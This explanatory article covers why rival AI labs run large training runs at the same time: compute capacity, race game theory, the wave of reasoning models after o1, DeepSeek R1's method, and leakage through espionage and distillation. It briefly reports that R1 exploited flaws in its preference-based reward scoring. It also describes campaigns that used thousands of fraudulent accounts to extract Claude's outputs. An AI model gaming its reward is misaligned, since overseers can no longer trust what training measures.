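# Simultaneous AI training runs: why rival labs and countries start them together, and what could slow them

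## What simultaneous training runs are and why their timing matters

A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces or substantially improves an AI model. Simultaneous training runs are large runs that rival developers carry out over the same months, with each developer choosing its own start date, size and precautions. As of late 2026, this is normal in the industry. Five American companies and about half a dozen Chinese ones train models of similar design for similar uses without waiting for one another.

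Rivalry alone gives each developer a reason to hurry. When training runs also overlap, many chances of an accident fall within a short period, and nobody has time to see how a rival's run turned out before starting the next one.

### What a run needs

An AI model is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, software feeds the model fragments of a vast body of data, compares its prediction of each next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and software scores the attempts and adjusts the parameters to make the better ones more likely. The standard measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Pretraining a conventional model takes roughly six operations per parameter per fragment,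 so ten times the parameters and ten times the data require a hundred times as many operations.

The largest training run with a public compute estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026), used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data. About half of the notable models in the underlying database, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so a larger run may exist. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips work at 15% to 35% of their peak speed during pretraining. Even at 35%, a single Nvidia H100, the industry's standard reference chip, would need about 86,000 years to repeat the Astra run. Developers therefore connect many chips together. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest systems already had more than 100,000 chips in early 2025 and drew as much power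 as a medium-sized city.

Besides chips and electricity, a developer needs data, which now includes text generated by other models, and staff who know which of many plausible designs will work at scale. That knowledge is expensive. Denain and Wu estimate that only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models, while the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. They put the share for final runs at 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, both Chinese companies.

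Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. There is a limit to how long a run is worth making, because a developer that starts early commits to the chips and methods of that date while both keep improving. Hardware improves by about 1.35 times a year for the same money and algorithms by about 3 times, or roughly 4 times together. If the model has to be ready on a fixed day, every extra month of training means starting a month sooner with worse tools. If *g* is the continuous growth rate (the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.4) and *T* is the run's length in years, the result is proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*), which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*, or 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI gives a range of 6 to 14 months for this limit and expects actual runs to reach it around 2027.

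### Who can mount one in late 2026

The best figures by company are a year old. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the computing capacity that five American frontier developers (those able to train models near the best in existence) used in December 2025. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
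|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These totals cover research and service to customers as well as training. Even so, a million H100-equivalents would be enough for a single company to do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. The totals have grown much larger since. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

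Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Other companies can rent capacity, which lowers the barrier to entry. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use. As a result, the number of very large models is rising. xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and Epoch AI's projected trend implies about thirty such models by the start of 2027.

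China is the only other country with several developers near the frontier, and its chip shortage is much more severe. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, compared Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites, with SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They estimated the power supply of Horinger's buildings from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then assumed the buildings were filled with chips in line with Huawei's sales, with four months between sale and use. Their estimate for November 2026 was about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is under 13% of Colossus 2. Further figures below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*.

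| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |
| Land clearing began | October 2023 | February 2025 |
| Projected size | 141,000 (early 2028) | 1,824,000 (early 2027) |

Chips explain far more of the gap than buildings and electricity do. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a ratio of less than three to one. But US export controls restrict what Huawei can make, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Chinese companies also have less money. China's six leading AI firms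 earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. DeepSeek plans a cluster of at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips, also in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI's projection for Horinger's next building implies that each chip is equivalent to about half an H100, which would make DeepSeek's cluster roughly the size of Horinger today.

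Rough arithmetic suggests that whether 7% rules a developer out depends on the size of the run. If every chip at a site worked on one job at 35% of peak speed, Colossus 2 could repeat the Astra run in about four weeks. Horinger would need about thirteen months, so long that starting later on better hardware would be the better choice. But Horinger could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in only six weeks, and that much computation may be enough for a very good model. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic has said most of its 2026 models took no more than that, though a reply notes that the company's strongest models may be exceptions. The hardware gap therefore limits the number and size of the large runs Chinese developers can make more than whether they can make them at all.

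### Why runs cluster without any agreement

In the spring of 2026, four rivals' sites passed 500,000 H100-equivalents within about two months: Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, by March 23; Colossus 2 by April 6; Meta's Prometheus by May 18; and OpenAI's Abilene site by May 23. The companies did not need to coordinate for this to happen. The dates are Epoch AI's estimates of when capacity came online. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that operators may split a site among many jobs and users, so the dates are only indirect evidence of when training runs took place.

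Much of the overlap between training runs comes from the supply of chips. Nvidia sells each new generation to nearly everyone at about the same time, and a chip of its current generation does the work of about two and a half H100s. Every buyer therefore has reason to start a new run when the chips arrive and to avoid starting a long one just before. Because runs are limited to eight or nine months, developers who start on the same hardware will also tend to finish within the same few seasons.

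Developers can follow each other's progress through public benchmarks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ranks rival models by the length of software task, measured in a human expert's working time, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% or 80% success rate. When one developer's model jumps ahead on such a chart, the others learn what has become possible, and customers learn who has fallen behind. Ideas also spread through papers and rumor, and Denain and Wu note that merely knowing something can be done lets followers concentrate their efforts. The clearest case is the wave of reasoning models after September 2024. How much followers save is harder to say. MiniMax's spending fits the theory that they can skip costly experiments, but Z.ai's doesn't, and the comparison includes only three companies.

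Investors also put pressure on developers. The largest cloud companies were on course for nearly $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and spending on that scale creates pressure to use the hardware soon. If the owner of Colossus 2 writes off the site over five years, it loses about $20 million a day whether or not anything is running there. Investors don't simply reward the biggest spender. OpenAI has advertised its lead in computing over Anthropic to them, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, but Axios cites a Bloomberg report that heavy spending had reduced demand for OpenAI's shares. Investors do punish developers that fall behind after spending the money, and every developer with a new cluster faces that risk at the same time.

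### Why nobody holds back alone

Common causes explain why runs coincide, but not why developers who worry about the pace keep to it. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Game theory gives two quite different accounts of such pressure.

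Two developers, A and B, can each race or show restraint. Racing means developing as fast as possible regardless of the state of safety work, and restraint means advancing only as fast as safety work allows. The numbers are payoffs, with A's listed first, and only their ranking matters for now.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

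If B shows restraint, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraint. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraint. Racing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both race and each get 2, when mutual restraint would have given them 4 each. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint would not last, even if both sides promised it, unless something outside the game changed the payoffs.

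Now lower one number, the reward for racing against a rival who restrains, from 5 to 3.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after a story of hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. Each player still does best to race if the other races, but now does best to hold back if the other holds back. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, a bad one where both race and a good one where both hold back. The problem is now trust, because each player would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

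Which table fits depends on what a developer thinks it would win by racing alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence could dominate the world. Anyone who holds that belief will give racing alone a payoff of 5. The paper's own argument implies a lower payoff, because a winner that loses control of its AI gains nothing. In the paper's assessment, China also does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. That would give the United States a very good reason to slow down in a stag hunt, but no reason in a prisoner's dilemma. The employees' statement reads like the work of people who see the race as a stag hunt, though signing it takes little sacrifice and proves nothing about what their companies would do.

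Trust gets harder to sustain as the number of players grows. With the same stag-hunt payoffs but more rivals, restraint is worth 4 if every rival also restrains and 0 otherwise, while racing is worth 3 if every rival restrains and 2 otherwise. If the chance that all of them restrain is *q*, restraint is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Restraint is therefore better only if *q* exceeds 2/3.

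Suppose each rival restrains with probability 0.9, independently of the others. With three rivals, *q* is 0.9³, or 0.73, and restraint has the higher expected payoff, 2.92 to 2.73. With four, *q* is 0.66, and racing has the higher payoff, 2.66 to 2.62. Adding one rival makes racing the better choice, even though each rival is as likely to restrain as before and the payoffs are unchanged. With ten rivals, each would have to restrain with a probability of about 0.96 for restraint to remain the better choice. The example is harsh in assuming that a single racer spoils restraint for everyone. It also treats rivals as independent, but real developers watch one another, so one firm's public commitment might make the others more likely to restrain. The formal race models of 2013 and 2026 treat these issues more carefully.

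### What simultaneity adds to rivalry

Rivals could in principle take turns, and a simple example shows what they lose by training at the same time. Suppose five developers each make a run with a 2% chance of disaster, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, even though each developer can truthfully describe its own run as 98% safe.

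The runs' risks are probably not independent, for the same reasons that the runs coincide. Developers who use the same chips, published methods and kinds of data may well share the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the common recipe has a hidden flaw, that a run on a flawed recipe ends in disaster one time in five, and that a sound recipe is safe. Each run still carries a 2% risk. Across five runs, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 9.6% to 6.7%, because disasters now tend to happen together. But the chance of two or more rises from 0.4% to 2.6%. Whether that is better or worse depends on whether the world could absorb a single disaster. If it could, the greater concern is several at once, which would leave nobody with a sound model to help with the response.

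Taking turns would also help most when developers share a flaw, because what one discovers applies to all. Suppose half of the runs on a flawed recipe give a clear warning short of disaster, and everyone then fixes the flaw. Five runs in sequence would have a 2.9% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 6.7% for five at once, where warnings come too late to help the other runs. The gain depends entirely on developers noticing warnings, disclosing them and acting on them. Simultaneous runs could get some of the same benefit if developers shared warnings while there was still time to stop. Taking turns would also put later developers at a disadvantage. If each run took three months, the fifth developer would start a year after the first. It would have better methods by then, but its four rivals would already be selling their models.

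## Reasoning models after September 2024: one result, many similar runs

The best-documented case of rivals making similar runs at the same time began on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Within five and a half months, three Chinese and three American developers had released models of the same kind. The dates below are the developers' own launch dates.

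| Date | Developer | Model | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview | 0 |
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| November 28, 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 |
| December 19, 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | 130 |
| January 20, 2025 | Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | 130 |
| February 17, 2025 | xAI | Grok 3, with a reasoning mode | 158 |
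| February 24, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with optional extended thinking | 165 |

OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, the day after Google's release, so the later developers were chasing a target that had already moved.

### How reasoning training works

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. For an essay, only people can supply one, or a second model trained to predict people's preferences. Mathematics and programming are easier, because software can compare a final answer with the known one or run a program against a set of tests. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek built a reasoning model almost entirely on such checks. Their first version, R1-Zero, started from an ordinary pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and repeated four steps:

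1. The model receives 32 problems and writes 16 attempts at each, putting its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.
2. Software gives each attempt a reward for a correct answer and a reward for following the format. Nothing in the score depends on how the model reasons.
3. For each problem, the software compares every attempt with the other 15. An attempt with reward *r* gets an "advantage" of (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, where both statistics come from the group of 16.
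4. The software adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and we count only the reward for correctness, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, that chance falls to 1.6%. The method therefore works only on a model that already gets the right answer some of the time.

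Before this training, DeepSeek's model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. After 10,400 rounds, or about 5.3 million attempts, it solved 77.9%.

DeepSeek didn't reward length, but the model's reasoning grew longer. Attempts in which the model checked its work and tried again were more often correct, so training made them more common. Words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training and surged after round 8,000. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment", but part of the explanation may be that the company doubled the maximum length of an attempt at round 8,200. Both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

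R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next it had the model answer many more problems and trained on about 600,000 of the correct answers, along with 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and safety, which were scored by other models. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because R1 began to exploit flaws in the scoring when trained on them for longer.

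### What OpenAI withheld and DeepSeek published

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, gave rivals a direction and a target. OpenAI disclosed that it had applied reinforcement learning to the model's chain of thought on a large scale. It also disclosed that accuracy kept rising both with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. Its previous model, GPT-4o, had solved 12% of the AIME problems and o1 solved 74%. (The preview that customers could actually use solved 45%.)

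OpenAI's announcement left out the algorithm, the training problems, the model size and the amount of computation. The company also hid the raw reasoning from users, and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. A rival could have trained a model directly on that text.

DeepSeek published nearly everything OpenAI had withheld about the method, including the algorithm, the scoring rules, the sequence of stages and many of the settings. It also released R1 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, against 79.2% for the December version of o1, and came close to o1 in competitive programming. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*).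 After January 2025, a developer with a good pretrained model no longer had to work out how o1 was made.

The January paper gave no costs or hardware, as heise online's *Deepseek-R1* points out. The *Nature* version added them in September. Training R1-Zero took 512 Nvidia H800 chips about 198 hours, and training R1 took the same chips about another 80 hours. Including the preparation of training data, the total was 147,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, which gives the much-quoted figure of $294,000.

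That price covers only the last step. It leaves out the underlying pretrained model, which cost about $6 million according to *Nature*'s news story, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper*. It also leaves out salaries, any failed experiments, and trial runs on a smaller model, which Guo and colleagues mention but don't price. Final runs made up 10% to 23% of research computing at the three companies Denain and Wu compared. If the same was true at DeepSeek, the $6.3 million it spent on the two models would imply a research computing bill of roughly $27 million to $63 million.

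Adding reasoning to V3 cost about 5% as much as V3 itself and took less than twelve days of computation. Any developer that already owned a strong pretrained model could therefore start a similar run within weeks of deciding to, without waiting for new chips or a new data center.

### Independent discovery or imitation

Most of the ingredients were older than o1. Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* traces asking a model to "think step by step" to a May 2022 paper. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's announcement. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that in the months before o1, Anthropic's models were already writing some thoughts that users couldn't see. Introducing its interview with OpenAI's o1 research team, the investment firm Sequoia Capital says many leading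 labs had long wanted to combine language models with reinforcement learning.

There is also evidence against direct copying. The data for DeepSeek's pretrained model ended in July 2024, before o1 was public, and DeepSeek has said that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs. But this is the company's own account, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages in their data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which their model may have learned indirectly.

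A developer can also adopt a rival's goal without copying its method, and from September 2024 every developer could see that building a reasoning model was within reach. DeepSeek may well have had its own method by then and still have owed its timing to OpenAI.

Release dates can't show whether OpenAI's announcement prompted the other companies' runs. The computation for R1-Zero took eight days, so a team that began from nothing on September 13 might have had a preview ready by November 20. OpenAI's being first is weak evidence, because some company had to be. The spacing of the releases is slightly more informative. The second came 69 days after the first, and no later gap exceeded 32 days. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI had a real head start and its announcement led the others to begin. The pattern could also arise if several companies' pretrained models became good enough for the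 method at about the same time, and eight releases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

Dated records of early experiments would be much better evidence. If DeepSeek's trial runs on the smaller model began before September 12, 2024, its work was independent at least in origin. If DeepSeek moved staff and chips to the project the following week, the announcement was the cause. No developer has published such records for 2024, but three episodes in mathematics and computer science show how useful they can be. In these episodes, researchers applied existing models to a problem rather than training new ones.

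In one case, two teams that didn't know of each other used AI models to solve the same open problem in quantum encryption on the same day, according to UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*. This could happen without contact because both had heard the problem at a talk in Berkeley earlier that month, and both had access to models that had become capable of solving it.

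A rumor prompted the second effort on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked for almost a year on whether the flow in equations of this kind can become infinitely fast at a point. According to Willison, they had a breakthrough on August 15, 2026. OpenAI began its attempt on September 1, after its researchers heard that somebody had solved two famous problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents, at a cost of millions of dollars, and a week later announced a proof for the full Navier–Stokes equations. Buckmaster had announced his and Alpöge's results on closely related problems 12 hours earlier, Quanta Magazine reports.

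OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the motive: "We were curious if ours could do it too." It is harder to establish whether anything more than the rumor reached OpenAI. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck denied that his team had used the pair's prompts or proofs. Scientific American reports that OpenAI solved one related problem by entirely different means but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to theirs. This similarity doesn't prove copying, because both teams built on the same earlier work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba. Buckmaster asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt, and the answer was a few days earlier. That timing showed that the effort followed the news, but not where the ideas came from.

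The third episode is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables satisfies a logical formula of a simple form. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis held that any method would still need at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm that beats every such bound. Natalia Samoilova (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, a report for the Russian science site N+1, notes that both companies published their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The result is purely theoretical so far. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm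 just tries every possibility unless the formula is far too large for any computer to store.

OpenAI announced its result on October 26. Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that its model found the central algorithm on October 16, ten days earlier. OpenAI's announcement therefore can't have prompted Anthropic's discovery, although it may have sped up publication. OpenAI may still have influenced Anthropic indirectly. Earlier in October, it had reported that an internal model had solved 372 mathematical problems, which gave every rival a reason to try its best model on famous ones.

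### What rivals' releases did to schedules

R1 alarmed the American companies. Heise online describes crisis meetings at competitors and a crash in Nvidia's share price. On January 27, 2025, Altman praised the model on X and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. That release was on its original schedule, since Altman had said on January 17, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks.

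R1 had a clearer effect on secrecy. At the end of January, Altman told users that OpenAI would show more of its models' reasoning, and he credited R1 with changing the company's mind. In early February OpenAI began showing a fuller version of the reasoning, though still not the raw text.

OpenAI's "code red" is a better-documented case of a rival's release changing plans. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, to strong reviews. About two weeks later, Altman told staff in a memo, which several news outlets obtained, to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. GPT-5.2 followed on December 11, a month after GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the extra resources had helped but were not the reason for releasing the model that week. She said it had been in development for many months.

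That is plausible, because a company can't begin and finish a large pretraining run in ten days. In that time it can change a launch date, the amount of testing before launch, or what its staff work on next. Reasoning training is quicker to start, as R1's twelve days show, and applying a finished model to a new problem is quicker still. A developer can respond to a rival faster when more of its progress comes from these short efforts.

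### How far apart the developers are

The gap between two developers depends on which dates one compares. OpenAI published o1's scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched the AIME result 130 days later. But OpenAI didn't release the full o1 until December 5, so the two products reached customers 46 days apart. The difference comes from the deployment lag, the time between a developer having a capability internally and rivals being able to see it. In October 2026, Anthropic's refutation was not public for at least ten days, so during that time OpenAI could not have learned from public sources that the two companies were level on that problem. The episode places them within weeks of each other at best-case mathematical research, though a single problem is weak evidence about their models in general.

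The gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. It combined many benchmarks into one index and measured how long Chinese developers took to match each level an American model had reached. R1's gap of about four months is at the short end of that range. The index covers only released models, so it misses any that developers on either side hold back.

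A developer that follows seven months later can also reach the same level for a little under half the cost, if hardware and algorithms together improve about fourfold a year and it has access to the better algorithms. That helps explain how Chinese companies with far fewer chips have stayed within a year of the leaders for most of this period.

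## How knowledge leaks between developers: copied outputs, departing staff and stolen secrets

How much a follower saves depends on what it can learn from the leader. At a minimum, it can learn that something works. It may also copy the method, train on the leader's outputs, hire the people who did the work, or steal the model's weights (its learned parameters).

### Results and methods

Once one developer shows that an approach works, others know where to spend their money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon matched once one had shown it was possible. Besides reasoning models, its main example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Epoch AI also estimates that training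 DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the computation used for OpenAI's o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. Neither case shows how much the news alone helped, because the followers also had hints about the method.

A full description of the method is worth more, and Denain and Wu's spending figures suggest an upper limit on how much computing it could save. If final training runs take 10% to 23% of a developer's research computing, a rival with a perfect description could skip the other 77% to 90%. MiniMax and Z.ai can read every published method, but they fall far short of that saving and still spend most of their research computing on work other than final training runs. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would also need perhaps three months to train a model, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. American developers read Chinese papers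 too, so published methods help both sides.

The best-documented theft of secret methods concerned hardware. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the US Justice Department, he pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs to escape detection. The material described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. While still at Google, he took a senior post at one Chinese startup and founded another. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. There is no public sign, however, that either startup used the files to build a competitive system.

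### The distillation campaigns

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original technique, the student learns to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next fragment of text. Commercial services don't reveal those probabilities, so an outsider has to train on the text alone. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but covertly distilling a rival's model is controversial.

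In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its response) with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, which open new accounts as fast as Anthropic bans old ones. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. The prompts covered a few valuable skills, mainly programming and the use of software tools, in tens of thousands of variations. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished response.

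Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

The numbers then grew. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The later counts below come from Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026).

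| Accused developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
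| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |

By September the methods had changed as well. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, gave the customers Claude's answers and kept those answers as training data. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training software, which is not included in counts of copied answers.

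These are one company's figures about its competitors, and Anthropic has long supported the chip export controls that hold those competitors back. But OpenAI has made a similar accusation, telling a House committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The best evidence independent of the American companies is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that they show increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. No court has tested the accusations. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) attributes this partly to the lack of a clear legal definition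 of distillation in either country.

The Chinese government first replied to the accusations about Moonshot's latest model in July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American developer, did use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so Thinking Machines didn't need false accounts. The ministry also pointed to how soon Chinese models follow American ones, apparently as evidence against copying, but a short gap doesn't rule out copying if Anthropic's account of MiniMax's 24-hour switch is right. A second reply,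 in September, called the accusations groundless but didn't address what each company had allegedly done, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

American industry is divided too. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, that defended distillation as an essential technique and asked for narrow legal remedies. Nvidia and Meta both have an interest in the outcome, because Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China and Meta releases some open-weight models.

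### What distillation can and cannot transfer

The strongest claim about distillation comes from a joint September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), which described it as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. The agencies say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but not by how much.

The agencies say DeepSeek drew on a dozen American models to train R1 and V3, but their list includes three that came out after R1. R1 was released in January 2025, a month before Claude 3.7 and more than half a year before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but DeepSeek can't have used those three American models to train the R1 that shook the market.

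Experiments give a better idea of what copying can do. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on worked solutions from three commercial models. Its score on grade-school arithmetic problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% when it was trained on questions and answers without the working. On harder competition problems, it scored between 12% and 16% after training on worked solutions and 11% after training on answers alone. The model evidently learned a way of working through problems that was enough for the easy ones.

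A larger student model can learn much more from distillation. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which then solved 72.6% of the AIME contest problems, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 28.9%. When DeepSeek trained the original 32-billion-parameter model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of distillation, it solved only 47%.

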